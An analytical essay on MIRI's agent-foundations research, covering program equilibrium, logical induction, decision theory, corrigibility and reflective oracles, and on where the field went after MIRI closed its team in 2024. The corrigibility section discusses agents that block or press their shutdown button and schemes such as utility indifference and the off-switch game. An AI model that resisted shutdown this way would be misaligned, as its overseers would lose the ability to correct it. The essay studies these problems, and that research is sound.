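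The economists therefore had the set-up, a program that cooperates without being open to exploitation, and a general theorem, but they had no program that could cooperate with a program different from itself. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch gives the example of two players who both write CliqueBot, one in C++ and the other in Python. The two programs defect against each other.

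Vladimir Slepnev found a way round this in an unpublished draft, and Barasz and colleagues developed his idea after working on it at a MIRI workshop. Their program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove from the standard axioms of arithmetic that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. If the axioms prove only true things, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

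Löb's theorem, which led an earlier agent to take five dollars when it could have had ten, guarantees that two FairBots cooperate when they meet. This isn't obvious, because each is looking for a proof about the other, so it might seem that they must search forever or give up and defect. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates" and B the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates", and write □A for "A has a proof".

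1. If A has a proof, the second FairBot will find it and cooperate, so □A → B. In the same way, □B → A.
2. A proof of "A and B" would contain a proof of each, so □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
3. The axioms are strong enough to prove step 2, because it follows from how the programs work.
4. By Löb's theorem, this is enough for A ∧ B to have a proof, so both programs find it and cooperate.

The argument still works if the two programs have different text, are written in different languages, or even use different axioms, as long as both sets of axioms are strong enough to carry out the steps above. FairBot wastes points by cooperating with a program that cooperates with everyone, when it could safely defect. Barasz and colleagues therefore built PrudentBot, which also requires a proof, in a slightly stronger system, that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates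 with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the program that cooperates with everyone.

Other outsiders had noticed CliqueBot's weakness before 2014. In *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma* (2000), the economist Mikio Nakayama extended Howard's program to cooperate with similar programs as well as identical ones, but somebody has to define in advance which programs count as kin. In *Program equilibrium* (2011), Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge let each program's choice depend on what the other does and looked for combinations of choices consistent with both programs. Barasz and colleagues object that in many interesting cases several combinations are consistent, or none is, so the method doesn't tell the programs what to do. The economists Peters and Szentes came closest in technique. In 2012 they described players as logical formulas that could refer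 to each other by number, but Critch notes that no computer could run these formulas.

Outsiders found the easy part of the result three times in 20 years, and at least two groups then worked on the hard part without using Löb's theorem. Slepnev and the participants in the MIRI workshop knew that theorem well, because MIRI was already struggling with it in its work on self-trust. In *Math for AI safety* (2026), the mathematician Lionel Levine calls the FairBot theorem deeply surprising, which suggests that it doesn't follow obviously from the set-up. Several groups were already working on the problem, so somebody might well have found the theorem eventually, though perhaps not for many years.

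In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a different program that does much of the same job without proofs. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies what that program does. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, but every level has a chance ε of stopping, so the chain ends after about 1/ε steps on average, or about 100 steps if ε = 0.01. With that ε, the program is very slightly exploitable, because it cooperates one time in a hundred even with an opponent that always defects. Oesterheld knew the earlier work, so this isn't an independent discovery, but it does show that somebody could have solved most of the practical problem without Löb's theorem.

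FairBot, as first described, may search forever for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Critch, then at MIRI, proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that search only proofs up to a fixed length. It implies that two FairBots with this limit will cooperate if the limit is high enough. Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have since checked this kind of cooperation by computer, and lists how high the limit must be as an open problem.

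### Logical induction

A FairBot either finds its proof or doesn't, but a reasoner facing logical uncertainty needs probabilities. *Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI, proposes a way to assign them using an imagined market in mathematical sentences. A share pays one dollar if its sentence turns out to be true, and the share's price each day is the probability the reasoner gives the sentence that day. Meanwhile, a slow process keeps proving theorems. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount.

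Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this condition. The main difficulty was that for some sentences about their own prices, such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents", every price seems to let a trader profit. At 40 cents the sentence is true and a share is worth a dollar, so a trader should buy, while at 60 cents it is false and a share is worthless, so he should sell. They solved this by requiring each trader's orders to change smoothly as the price changes. A trader then can't switch instantly from buying everything to selling everything at 50 cents, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees a price at which he has no profitable order. They derived many other properties from the one condition about profit, including that the prices of provable sentences tend to one dollar, often long before anyone finds the proofs.

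A participant in Wentworth's thread named logical induction as a highly counterfactual discovery and judged that nobody else had been close. Its ingredients already existed. Bruno de Finetti had explained probabilities as betting prices in the 1930s, and Haim Gaifman had studied probabilities over logical sentences in 1964. In 2001 Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk rebuilt much of probability theory from the idea that no gambler can get rich without risk. Hutter and three colleagues assigned probabilities to the sentences of an expressive logical language in 2013, but no computer could calculate them in general. Nobody outside MIRI and its associates seems to have combined these ideas in the 15 years after Shafer and Vovk's book.

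That gap is shorter than Shannon's 20 years. It is also weaker evidence, because we don't know of many others who tried and failed, whereas MIRI had several people working on the problem from about 2013. The result may have been hard to find, or few others may have wanted it. A donor might not care which, since in both cases nobody else would have produced it soon, but the difference matters if more people are about to enter the field.

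Another participant argued that logical inductors run into a barrier almost as troublesome as the one they avoid, because some traders can appear to get rich by buying ever larger quantities of sentences in less and less likely circumstances. A respondent mentioned unpublished work on a slightly weaker condition that does not count these traders as winning and is equivalent to the original condition for any prices a computer can calculate.

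### Decision theory without updating

The best case for replaceability comes from philosophy. In one thought experiment, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. The coin lands tails. Paying now gains you nothing, so under most theories of rational choice you should refuse. But if you had chosen a policy before the toss, you would have chosen to pay, because the expected value of that policy is ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950.

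Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, you pay. You choose the policy that looks best given your initial probabilities, then follow it whatever you observe. In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares published a related theory, functional decision theory. They treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function that a good predictor also has to compute, so you should choose the output that would have the best results everywhere the function is computed, including inside the predictor.

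Philosophers had reached similar conclusions by other routes. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argued that a rational person would become disposed to cooperate with others who have the same disposition, even when breaking an agreement would benefit them more at the time. This works only if people can see each other's dispositions fairly well, much as the programs above read each other's code. Christopher Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) is very close to Dai's proposal. It recommends the act that your earliest self would have wanted to bind you to, whether or not you ever had the chance to bind yourself. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 2012 that a predictor can be responding to a person's decision itself, so even someone who judges acts only by what they cause should choose the act the predictor rewards.

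Gauthier wrote more than 20 years before Dai, so he certainly worked independently. Meacham's paper appeared within about a year of Dai's post and came out of a debate among academic philosophers, with no obvious debt to LessWrong, so this looks like simultaneous independent discovery. But none of the three philosophers quite had the idea of one function computed in two places, which matters most when the agent is a program that someone can copy.

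Dai wasn't on MIRI's staff either. He was one of several people who worked on decision theory unpaid because they found it interesting and could discuss it with others online. If MIRI had never hired a decision theorist, updateless decision theory might well have appeared when it did, but the 2017 paper might not have been written.

### Corrigibility

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, 2014) describes the shutdown problem, a year after Yudkowsky and Steinhardt argued about the shutdown button. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when its makers press a button, doesn't try to press the button or prevent anyone from pressing it, and builds the same behaviour into any machine it makes.

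They examined an idea of Armstrong's called utility indifference. The agent has one goal for normal operation, with utility U_N, and another for shutting down, with utility U_S. If someone presses the button, the agent gets U_S + θ, where

θ = E[U_N | not pressed] − E[U_S | pressed].

The correction θ makes the agent expect the same utility whether or not the button is pressed, so the agent gains nothing by pressing the button or blocking it. But the agent also gains nothing by keeping the button working, or by giving one to the machines it builds. The paper therefore stated the problem precisely and showed that one promising solution fails.

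Two better-known papers followed in 2016. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Armstrong asked when a learning system that people sometimes interrupt will learn to avoid the interruptions. They showed that Q-learning, a standard learning method, does not, and that a small change stops Sarsa, another standard method, from doing so. *The Off-Switch Game*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues at Berkeley, including Stuart Russell, analysed when a robot has a reason to let its owner switch it off. Suppose a robot thinks its plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8 to its owner. Going ahead is worth 1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits for an owner who knows the plan's value and will stop a harmful plan, it expects ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. More generally, if the plan has uncertain value u, waiting is worth E[max(u, 0)], which is at least as large as both E[u] and 0.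 So the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone as long as it is unsure and the owner chooses well.

Neither paper was independent of MIRI. Armstrong co-wrote both *Corrigibility* and the DeepMind paper, and the Berkeley paper cites *Corrigibility*. Still, academics and company researchers took up the problem within two years of MIRI stating it clearly, which is more than they did for self-trust. They also changed the problem into one they could solve. Neither paper explains how an agent could pass corrigibility on to machines it builds, so the hardest part of the original problem remained unsolved.

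### Reflective oracles

The last case began with the problem that two agents like AIXI can't properly consider each other, just as AIXI can't consider a world that contains AIXI. Game theorists had a version of this problem. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who update their beliefs rationally will learn to predict each other, provided each player's beliefs start with a grain of truth, meaning some positive probability on what the others will actually do. But it was very hard to find a large set of strategies that allowed every player to have such beliefs and also play optimally, and several later papers proved that this was impossible for various sets.

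In 2015 Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A program can query it about whether any program, including one that uses the same oracle, will output 1 with probability greater than p. A program could create a contradiction by querying the oracle about itself and then doing the opposite of what the oracle predicts. The oracle avoids this by answering at random when the probability is exactly p. If such a program queries whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half, it gets "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and so outputs 1 exactly half the time. A fixed-point theorem of the kind John Nash used for games guarantees that some oracle gives consistent answers about every program at once.

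In 2016 Taylor and Fallenstein worked with Jan Leike, who had been Hutter's student in Australia, to solve the grain-of-truth problem with these oracles. They also showed that a computer could approximate a suitable oracle ever more closely. No independent equivalent is well known, although game theorists had known of the problem for 23 years and had strong professional reasons to solve it. This result is therefore a somewhat better candidate for a singleton than logical induction, for which there were fewer obvious competitors.

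In 2025 Cole Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor extended the solution to a much wider class of games, including games whose rules the players don't know at the start. The same year, Google researchers led by Alexander Meulemans used reflective oracles in a theory of agents that predict their own actions as part of the world. Both papers start from MIRI's construction, so they are evidence that other people will build on such a result once they have it, but they don't show when anyone else would have found it.

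### How much five results can show

| Result | Nearest outside work | Gap | Independent of MIRI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation by mutual proof (2014) | McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz on identical programs; Nakayama on similar ones | Outsiders 10 to 30 years earlier | Yes, but without the use of Löb's theorem |
| Logical induction (2016) | Gaifman on probabilities of sentences; Shafer and Vovk on betting | Outsiders 52 and 15 years earlier | Yes, but only the ingredients |
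| Updateless decision theory (2009) and functional decision theory (2017) | Gauthier, Meacham and Spohn | Gauthier 23 years before Dai; Meacham 1 year and Spohn 3 years after him | Apparently yes, and close in substance |
| Corrigibility (2014) | Safe interruptibility; the off-switch game | Outsiders 2 years later | No |
| Reflective oracles (2015) | Kalai and Lehrer's grain-of-truth problem | Problem posed 22 years earlier; no known equivalent solution | The problem yes; later papers build on MIRI's solution |

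Decision theory is the only one of the five cases in which outsiders independently reached much the same result within a few years. Even if the five were a random sample of MIRI's work, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate of independent discovery would run from under 1 per cent to about 72 per cent. The count could be zero if Meacham's theory is judged too different from functional decision theory, or two if mutual proof is included because economists had so much of it.

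The sample isn't random either, because these are the results people remember. Clancy's evidence suggests that important work is more likely than ordinary work to have several discoverers. MIRI's minor theorems may therefore have been less replaceable than these five results, though losing a minor theorem usually matters less. The table also shows only whether outsiders reached MIRI's particular results, so it would leave out a better theory that somebody might have developed if MIRI's had not come first.

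In every row, outsiders had either reached the general problem or some of the tools independently, or took the problem up soon after MIRI stated it. They were much less likely to produce the specific theorem. They got further where they had their own professional reasons to care, as economists did about cooperation and philosophers did about prediction.

A fairer test would use the research that MIRI has kept private since 2018, because other people would still have had a reason to look for the same results. MIRI could check how many of those results outsiders have since published.

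## What happened when MIRI closed its agent-foundations team?

In a strategy update in January 2024, MIRI told its supporters that policy and communications would probably matter more than research from then on, but it gave no hint that it was about to close a research team. It listed technical alignment research among the things it would keep investing in, and said it was expanding its research staff. In April Harlan Stewart, who had recently joined to write the newsletter, repeated that MIRI was still supporting various technical research programmes, but the new research team he announced would work on AI regulation.

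Agent foundations had been in a weak position for some time. MIRI described its support for the programme in 2021 and 2022 as "smaller-scale", and Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, no longer thought anyone should be attempting this kind of work yet. They believed that humans were not clever enough to align a powerful AI. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first, perhaps by copying minds into computers, and to leave alignment to the cleverer people who resulted. Time also seemed short. In an autumn 2023 poll answered by most of MIRI's researchers, the median estimate was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away, and MIRI had already spent about ten years on agent foundations.

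One staff member dissented in a footnote to the January update, arguing that research was MIRI's real advantage in the medium to long term. Even that person mainly wanted research that would help regulators and would draw some of its theory from the agent-foundations experience.

### The decision in June

MIRI announced in its June newsletter that the team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. MIRI said AI had advanced so quickly that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results in time.

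MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus or using fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity receives donations and handles accounts for a group that isn't a legal entity. The team would have run itself on money donors had earmarked for it, much as a forecasting project called AI Impacts already did under MIRI. The leaders decided that parting ways made more sense, but didn't explain why.

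A puzzled LessWrong reader asked why MIRI, which wanted governments to halt AI development, would not at least sponsor research on the problems somebody would have to solve in the time a halt provided. Rob Bensinger, of MIRI's communications staff, replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders lacked "enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular". He added that he personally considered the work's existence net-positive, but did not attribute this view to the leadership.

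In the same reply, Bensinger said that MIRI would take on a project only if it was promising and was either a good fit for MIRI or unlikely to happen anywhere else. The last condition concerns whether others would do the work if MIRI didn't. MIRI's leaders said they dropped the team because they thought its work unpromising, rather than because they expected the work to continue without them, though they also announced that the researchers would carry on. In December 2024 MIRI was still supporting some other alignment research.

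MIRI doesn't seem to have closed the team for lack of money. A participant in a later online discussion pointed out that MIRI had plenty of savings and had judged the research not worth spending them on. A MIRI employee, speaking only for himself, has since called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that its ideas became basic to discussions of agency. He also wrote that projects at MIRI have a chance only when someone with a clear vision owns them. If he is right, the team's record was not enough to keep it open once Soares and Yudkowsky had lost hope.

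A donor who wanted to revive the team had to disagree with the people who had founded it and knew it best. If the team had closed because it ran out of money, any donor who liked the work could have revived it.

### Six months without a grant

The team began losing research time before it closed. Abram Demski, one of the researchers who lost their jobs, wrote in August 2024 that the decision process had used up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and that grant applications and job-hunting had taken more. If "much" means half, he lost about three months of work while MIRI was still paying him.

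Demski had no new funding by then. Several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue roughly the same research, so he did, and he opened an account on Patreon, a site where supporters pay monthly. He didn't expect it to become his main income. Readers told him he was asking for too little. One had chosen the $50 tier partly because it was the highest. When Demski added a $500 tier, someone promptly took it. Another reader suggested a tier of $10,000 a month, to pay for a full-time researcher.

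Meanwhile, one supporter of the team was trying to find it a new home. The supporter had at first thought the closure was a serious mistake and had drafted an open letter against it. After talking to the researchers, the supporter decided they would be better off in their own institution, where they could raise money and choose their agendas without depending on leaders who had no hope for the work. Someone else also expected the split to help with funding, because donors who disliked MIRI's politics could now support the research.

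The researchers had not agreed on a leader or a shared agenda, and some of their supporters doubted that they should. One supporter expected to start with an umbrella organisation for individual researchers, which might later become a team. An attempt to set up such an organisation, called AFFINE, raised little money. The researchers had no joint employer for about two years.

### Where the researchers went

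MIRI's announcement named only Garrabrant, so the other team members have to be inferred from other sources. Demski has said that he lost his job in the closure. Sam Eisenstat, a mathematician who had previously worked at Google, studied logical uncertainty and decision theory at MIRI. Jeremy Gillen was a MIRI researcher in early 2024, when he and Peter Barnett published a report arguing that misalignment is the default result of training powerful AI. An older staff page also lists Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on the foundations of rational agency, but its age makes it poor evidence of who was on the team in June 2024.

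By September 2026 the first four were working together again. Gillen announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that he, Demski, Eisenstat, Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni would continue research "in the spirit of the MIRI Agent Foundations team". Resolution is a large nonprofit started in 2026 by researchers from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a research group. They hope that combining theory and experiment, and using AI heavily to speed up both, will give people better grounds for confidence before anyone trains a superintelligent system. Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, provided the money; its staff had doubted MIRI's programme in 2017. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* promised pay well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer. The grant covers all of Resolution's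 work, so it doesn't show how much Coefficient Giving would have paid for agent foundations alone.

Demski's path in between is the best documented. In his January 2026 *Understanding Trust Project Update*, he reported that grants and donations had funded his research in 2025 and would do so in 2026. He was still working on what he calls tiling, the question of when an agent that can rewrite itself will preserve the properties that make it safe. This is the old problem of self-trust, which few people outside MIRI's circle had taken up.

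Demski published two papers on it through ILIAD, the theory conference. The first, *Understanding Trust*, treats self-modification as a special kind of action whose effects the agent knows for certain. In the second, *Communication & Trust*, any action might disrupt the agent's reasoning, and the agent has to estimate the probability. This is closer to a real machine's situation, since it could damage its own computer by walking down a wet staircase. Demski called the second paper an incremental improvement.

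Eisenstat wrote *Condensation*, a theory of what concepts are. Demski reviewed it at length in November 2025 and said it was the source of most of his hope for the coming year. He thought it might help researchers define agency and corrigibility so that the definitions still make sense after a machine changes how it divides up the world. In late 2024, Garrabrant and Eisenstat also published *Factored Space Models*, a theory of cause and effect, with four co-authors.

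The new team's first projects follow directly from this work. One builds on *Condensation*, another on Demski's writing about trust, and a third looks for better foundations for game theory. These researchers, at least, continued to work on agent foundations in the narrow sense after the closure.

Most of the people who continued the work after the closure, though, were former members of MIRI's team. The replacement fraction includes their work as well as newcomers', so it may have been high. Suppose the four researchers would have done eight researcher-years of work at MIRI in the two years after the closure, but each instead worked at half speed for the first six months and at full speed afterwards. They would have lost one researcher-year, and the replacement fraction would be 7/8. If two of them had spent both years on other things and the other two had lost no time, it would be 1/2.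 Only Demski has given a detailed public account of how he spent the period, so either figure is possible.

A high figure would show that these four people were committed to the work. It would be much weaker evidence that other people would have done it if all four had retired. The researchers were also lucky in their timing. Resolution's founders did not set it up to rescue MIRI's old team, and in June 2024 nobody could have counted on there being a nonprofit with $160 million that wanted theorists.

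### Counting the output

Any comparison of the team's output before and after the closure depends heavily on what one counts. One rough measure is the list in Gillen's announcement of 14 theories, papers and essays that the new team wants to build on, ranging from logical induction to *Condensation*. Ten appeared before July 2022. One, Demski's essay *Meaning and Agency*, appeared in the last two years before the closure, and three appeared in the two years after it: *Factored Space Models*, *Understanding Trust* and *Condensation*.

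People who know the subject chose the items in this count, so minor posts don't inflate it. But the researchers were choosing their own work, and four items from four years are very few. Research also takes a long time to appear, so some of what came out after June 2024 began at MIRI. *Factored Space Models*, for example, develops ideas that Garrabrant had published there in 2021.

MIRI's secrecy is the largest source of distortion in a simple count of public research before and after the team closed. The public record of the earlier period leaves out whatever MIRI kept private, and Demski deliberately became more open after he left. He wrote that years of highly secretive work had left him somewhat burned out. He also thought that secrecy had slowed the research significantly, because private work gets less feedback, though some people at MIRI disagreed. In November 2025 he attended a writing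 residency and published a post every day, many on subjects he had wanted to write about for some time. Those thirty posts would look like a large burst of new research in the count, although much of the thinking was older.

The rise from one item to three makes a collapse unlikely, but it isn't evidence that the researchers got more done without MIRI. The openness was still a gain for anyone outside MIRI, since other people can build only on results they can read. If Demski is right about feedback, the closure may have made his remaining hours more productive while reducing their number.

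There is no good control group for judging the effect of the closure. MIRI had been reducing its research since late 2020, so a comparison starting in 2022 begins with a team already in decline. The years when the programme had its leaders' full support might be a fairer baseline. Other organisations also began to fund theoretical alignment work during the period being compared, which would have helped these researchers whether or not MIRI had kept them.

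### Did the exit put other people off?

Closing a group can reduce research even if all its researchers carry on, because other people may take the closure as a sign that the subject isn't worth pursuing. In January 2024, a reader of MIRI's strategy update predicted that MIRI would probably fail to gain much political influence but would "succeed at dissuading people from doing technical research". The former MIRI researcher who replied to Wentworth thought many people had taken MIRI's retreat that way.

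At least one person did reason this way in public. The participant who mentioned MIRI's savings argued that MIRI was the first funder of AI safety research and had a good record, so its refusal to fund more should count in any discussion of neglected approaches. The person arguing the other side partly agreed. He took MIRI's exit as evidence that agent foundations in the narrow sense, the work MIRI used to fund, would probably not produce many useful results. But he wouldn't extend that judgement to agent foundations in the broad sense, and he was optimistic about research on natural abstractions, Wentworth's programme, which asks whether different minds would arrive at the same concepts because of how the world is structured.

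MIRI's leaders had said that the work was too slow, and whether that makes it hopeless depends on when one expects superintelligence. A mathematician who expects it in 30 years could accept everything MIRI said about the pace of progress and still start work on self-trust, while someone who shared MIRI's median estimate of nine years would have more reason to do something else.

Someone can share most of MIRI's pessimism and still choose the work MIRI gave up, as Gillen did. He wrote that the new team's research is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and that delaying superintelligence is generally a higher priority than technical safety work. He joined Resolution anyway because he sees value in gradually building the knowledge that alignment will need, and because he finds the questions interesting in themselves. He also feared that Resolution's plans to automate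 research might help make AI more capable, and he said that joining did not mean he endorsed everything else the organisation did.

There is little sign among former staff, newcomers or funders that the exit discouraged people on a large scale. The four researchers all continued or came back. Another MIRI employee left on good terms around the start of 2026 to do alignment research full time, working with Wentworth on natural abstractions while waiting for a decision on a grant. As for newcomers, *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) invited applications for a five-day conference of about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, the third in its series. A major funder gave Resolution far more than MIRI had ever spent in a year, although the money also paid for much besides agent foundations.

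This is enough to reject the strong claim that MIRI's exit persuaded nearly everyone to abandon the approach, but it can't rule out a milder effect. A conference with room for 35 people would be full whether 40 applied or 400, and a student who read about the closure and chose another subject wouldn't appear in any records. The field might have grown faster if MIRI had stayed. MIRI had also been publicly pessimistic since at least 2021, when Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim", so some people may have given up well before the team closed. Comparing the field before and after June 2024 would miss them.

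### People without an institution

While the team was at MIRI, the organisation ran workshops for newcomers, gave them time to learn the subject and paid some of them to stay. Fallenstein had learned the work this way. A count of what four experienced researchers do after they leave omits this training, since they had finished their own years before.

Demski kept some of the work going. In spring 2025 he took on four people through AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme that matches newcomers with research projects. Two of them, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, became co-authors of *Understanding Trust*, and in January 2026 the group was still holding weekly meetings that others could join. He also arranged to mentor in summer 2026 for MATS, a larger programme of the same kind. He made less progress on videos explaining his research, a job that a larger organisation could have given to someone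 else. He had put only two recordings online by January 2026, because he disliked listening to himself.

This was real training, but it depended on Demski, whose funding was temporary, and on programmes run by others. Neither he nor the programmes could offer students jobs afterwards. If he had taken a post at an AI company in 2024, most of the training would have ended.

Supporters had hoped to house the team under the name AFFINE, but AFFINE became a training project instead. In 2026 it brought thirty people to the Czech Republic for a month, with Demski, Hänni and Vanessa Kosoy among the mentors. AFFINE's organisers think that most training programmes push newcomers towards the wrong problems. In their view, students who have to show results within a few months will choose questions they can study with methods from another science, and nobody has such methods for the deepest questions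 about minds.

The organisers therefore told participants that nobody would judge them on output. The participants didn't believe it, and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. The organisers had more success when they said openly that the aim was ambitious theory, and that nobody could make much progress on it in a month. Good mentors were also scarce, so participants used an app to list the topics they could explain, and taught one another.

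A month later, participants gave the seminar 9.1 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it, and each was still in touch with about seven of the others. This suggests that they enjoyed it and made friends, but it doesn't show whether any of them will become researchers. A number of them wanted to work in governance or public communication.

A month-long seminar also can't replace a job. AFFINE's organisers know this, and hope eventually to build a permanent hub and support several research organisations. In their 2026 funding request, the core team of three asked for enough to pay themselves the minimum wage for two months while they prepared the next seminar and looked for money to run it.

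Resolution is better placed to do what MIRI once did. Gillen said that his team would soon recruit more experienced researchers, and later interns and juniors. If it does, people will again be paid to learn the subject from those who know it best. Anyone who wanted to start between July 2024 and the summer of 2026 did not have that opportunity, and most of the researchers the field lost in those two years would be unidentified.

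## Who does agent-foundations research now, and is it the same research?

While MIRI's former researchers had no shared employer, other people were also working on the theory of agents, some of whom had started long before the closure. Nobody has a reliable count of them. The most detailed attempt is Shallow Review, a survey of technical AI safety published every year since 2023. It divides the subject into research agendas and estimates the size of most of them in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is the work of one full-time person.

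For 2025 it estimates 1 to 10 FTEs working on natural abstractions, and the same range for tiling agents, Demski's subject. It estimates 3 for the learning-theoretic agenda, which Vanessa Kosoy leads. The row called "agent foundations" has no figure. For comparison, the estimate for reverse-engineering trained neural networks is 100 to 200.

### Somewhere between 8 and 73 people

The review lists nine agendas under theory and gives figures for eight of them, which total 14 to 73 FTEs. Even the lower figure may be too high, because some people appear more than once. Demski is listed under both agent foundations and tiling agents, and Eisenstat under agent foundations and natural abstractions. John Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell appear under both natural abstractions and an agenda that uses formal models to predict how very capable systems will behave.

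The ranges can also overstate how many people are involved. Demski is the only person listed under tiling agents, so "1 to 10" may mean one. Alex Altair's group had the same range in 2024, and Altair said the real figure, averaged over the year, was 2.

Shallow Review uses only public information, and its *Methodology* says that leaving someone out is not strong evidence that the person's work is irrelevant. It also says that the review mostly captures work on problems that already lend themselves to papers, which is a drawback in a field where people can think for a year before they have anything to publish. The compilers redraw the categories every year. Altair's group had its own entry in 2024, but in 2025 he shared a row with Demski and Eisenstat. The review had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, partly because the compilers looked harder. Comparing editions therefore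 can't show whether agent foundations grew or shrank after MIRI's team closed.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts people by organisation instead. It lists about 620 full-time equivalents (FTEs) at 68 active technical organisations. Only eight of those FTEs are in agent foundations: five at Dovetail (Altair's group), two at Kosoy's group and one at Orthogonal (a European nonprofit). It lists ten more at MIRI until the closure there. On these figures, the closure removed ten of what would have been 18 FTEs, more than half of the organised field.

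This count leaves out anyone without a listed employer, which in 2025 included Demski, Wentworth and Lorell. Its compiler found organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then estimated their staff from their websites. A reader who does technical safety research at a university objected that this method misses academics who don't call their work AI safety, and the compiler agreed. The count would therefore omit philosophers who work on decision theory but don't describe it as AI safety.

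### The main groups in late 2026

| Group | Began | Size | Known funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's laboratory, CORAL | 2017 | 2 or 3 | ARIA, UK AI Security Institute, Survival and Flourishing Fund, Long-Term Future Fund, MIRI, a donor lottery |
| Wentworth and Lorell | About 2020 | 2, plus collaborators | None listed for 2025 |
| Alignment Research Center | 2021 | 4 in 2025, growing in 2026 | None listed for 2025 |
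| Vincent Conitzer's university group | 2022 | 8 in 2025 | For its research area: Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind and others |
| Orthogonal | 2023 | 1 in 2025 | None listed for 2025 |
| Dovetail | 2024, as a group | 2 leaders and 4 to 6 others | Long-Term Future Fund, then ARIA |
| AIXI Labs | 2026 | 2 researchers and 4 fellows | UK AI Security Institute, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Coefficient Giving |
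| Resolution's agent-foundations team | 2026 | 5 | Coefficient Giving |

Without Conitzer's group and the Alignment Research Center, whose work is further from MIRI's, the total is roughly 22 to 25 people. Several are part-time or on fellowships lasting a few months.

Kosoy wants a mathematical theory that covers both people and machines, so that "this AI is aligned with that person" becomes something one could prove. Much of her work uses infra-Bayesianism. An ordinary hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave things open. It might hold that every second digit in a sequence is a 1 and make no claim about the rest. Formally, the hypothesis is a set H of probability distributions, and the agent picks the policy π with the best worst case, where U is its utility:

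max over π of ( min over μ in H of E[U | π, μ] ).

An agent can use such a hypothesis without a complete description of its world, or of another agent as complicated as itself. Kosoy hopes this will avoid the grain-of-truth problem, which MIRI's researchers solved with reflective oracles. Kosoy writes in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* that the laboratory consisted of her and Alex Appel and had spent about $400,000 in a year. Some of this money came from MIRI as a grant to Kosoy personally, so MIRI was funding at least some agent-foundations research outside the organisation.

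Wentworth and Lorell study what makes something a natural concept. Suppose you flip a bent coin 2,000 times. You can estimate its bias fairly accurately from either the first thousand flips or the last thousand, and once you know the bias, seeing one half doesn't help you predict the other. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable like the bias a natural latent. If the everyday world is full of natural latents, different minds should tend to settle on the same ones, and a person could hope to tell a machine what she wants using concepts they share.

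Altair's group asks what must be inside a system that behaves like an agent. One of the sample projects Dovetail (2025) offered applicants starts from a theorem by Richens and colleagues, who proved that a policy able to achieve every goal in a certain set must contain enough information to reconstruct its whole environment. The project is to find a more plausible set of goals for which the same conclusion holds. Another sample project is an open problem from Wentworth and Lorell.

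The Alignment Research Center studies trained neural networks. Its researchers want a formal account of what counts as an explanation of a network's behaviour, which they could use to predict when an unfamiliar input will make the network do something extreme. If a network does something disastrous on one input in a billion, an engineer who tests a million random inputs has about a 99.9 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. With an explanation of how the network works, the engineer might be able to work out the probability of a disaster without ever finding a bad input.

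AIXI Labs, the newest of these groups, is named after AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. Cole Wyeth, one of its two known researchers, says on his profile page that he is a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo and that Hutter advises him. The group's central question is how to teach an agent to act competently for us without the agent corrupting the teaching. A very capable agent can make mistakes that nobody can undo, whereas textbook theories of learning by trial and error usually assume that the learner can recover from any mistake. The agent therefore has to generalise correctly about dangers it has never encountered. AIXI Labs thinks that algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of how short a program can produce given data, is the right language for this problem, and that universities have largely abandoned it.

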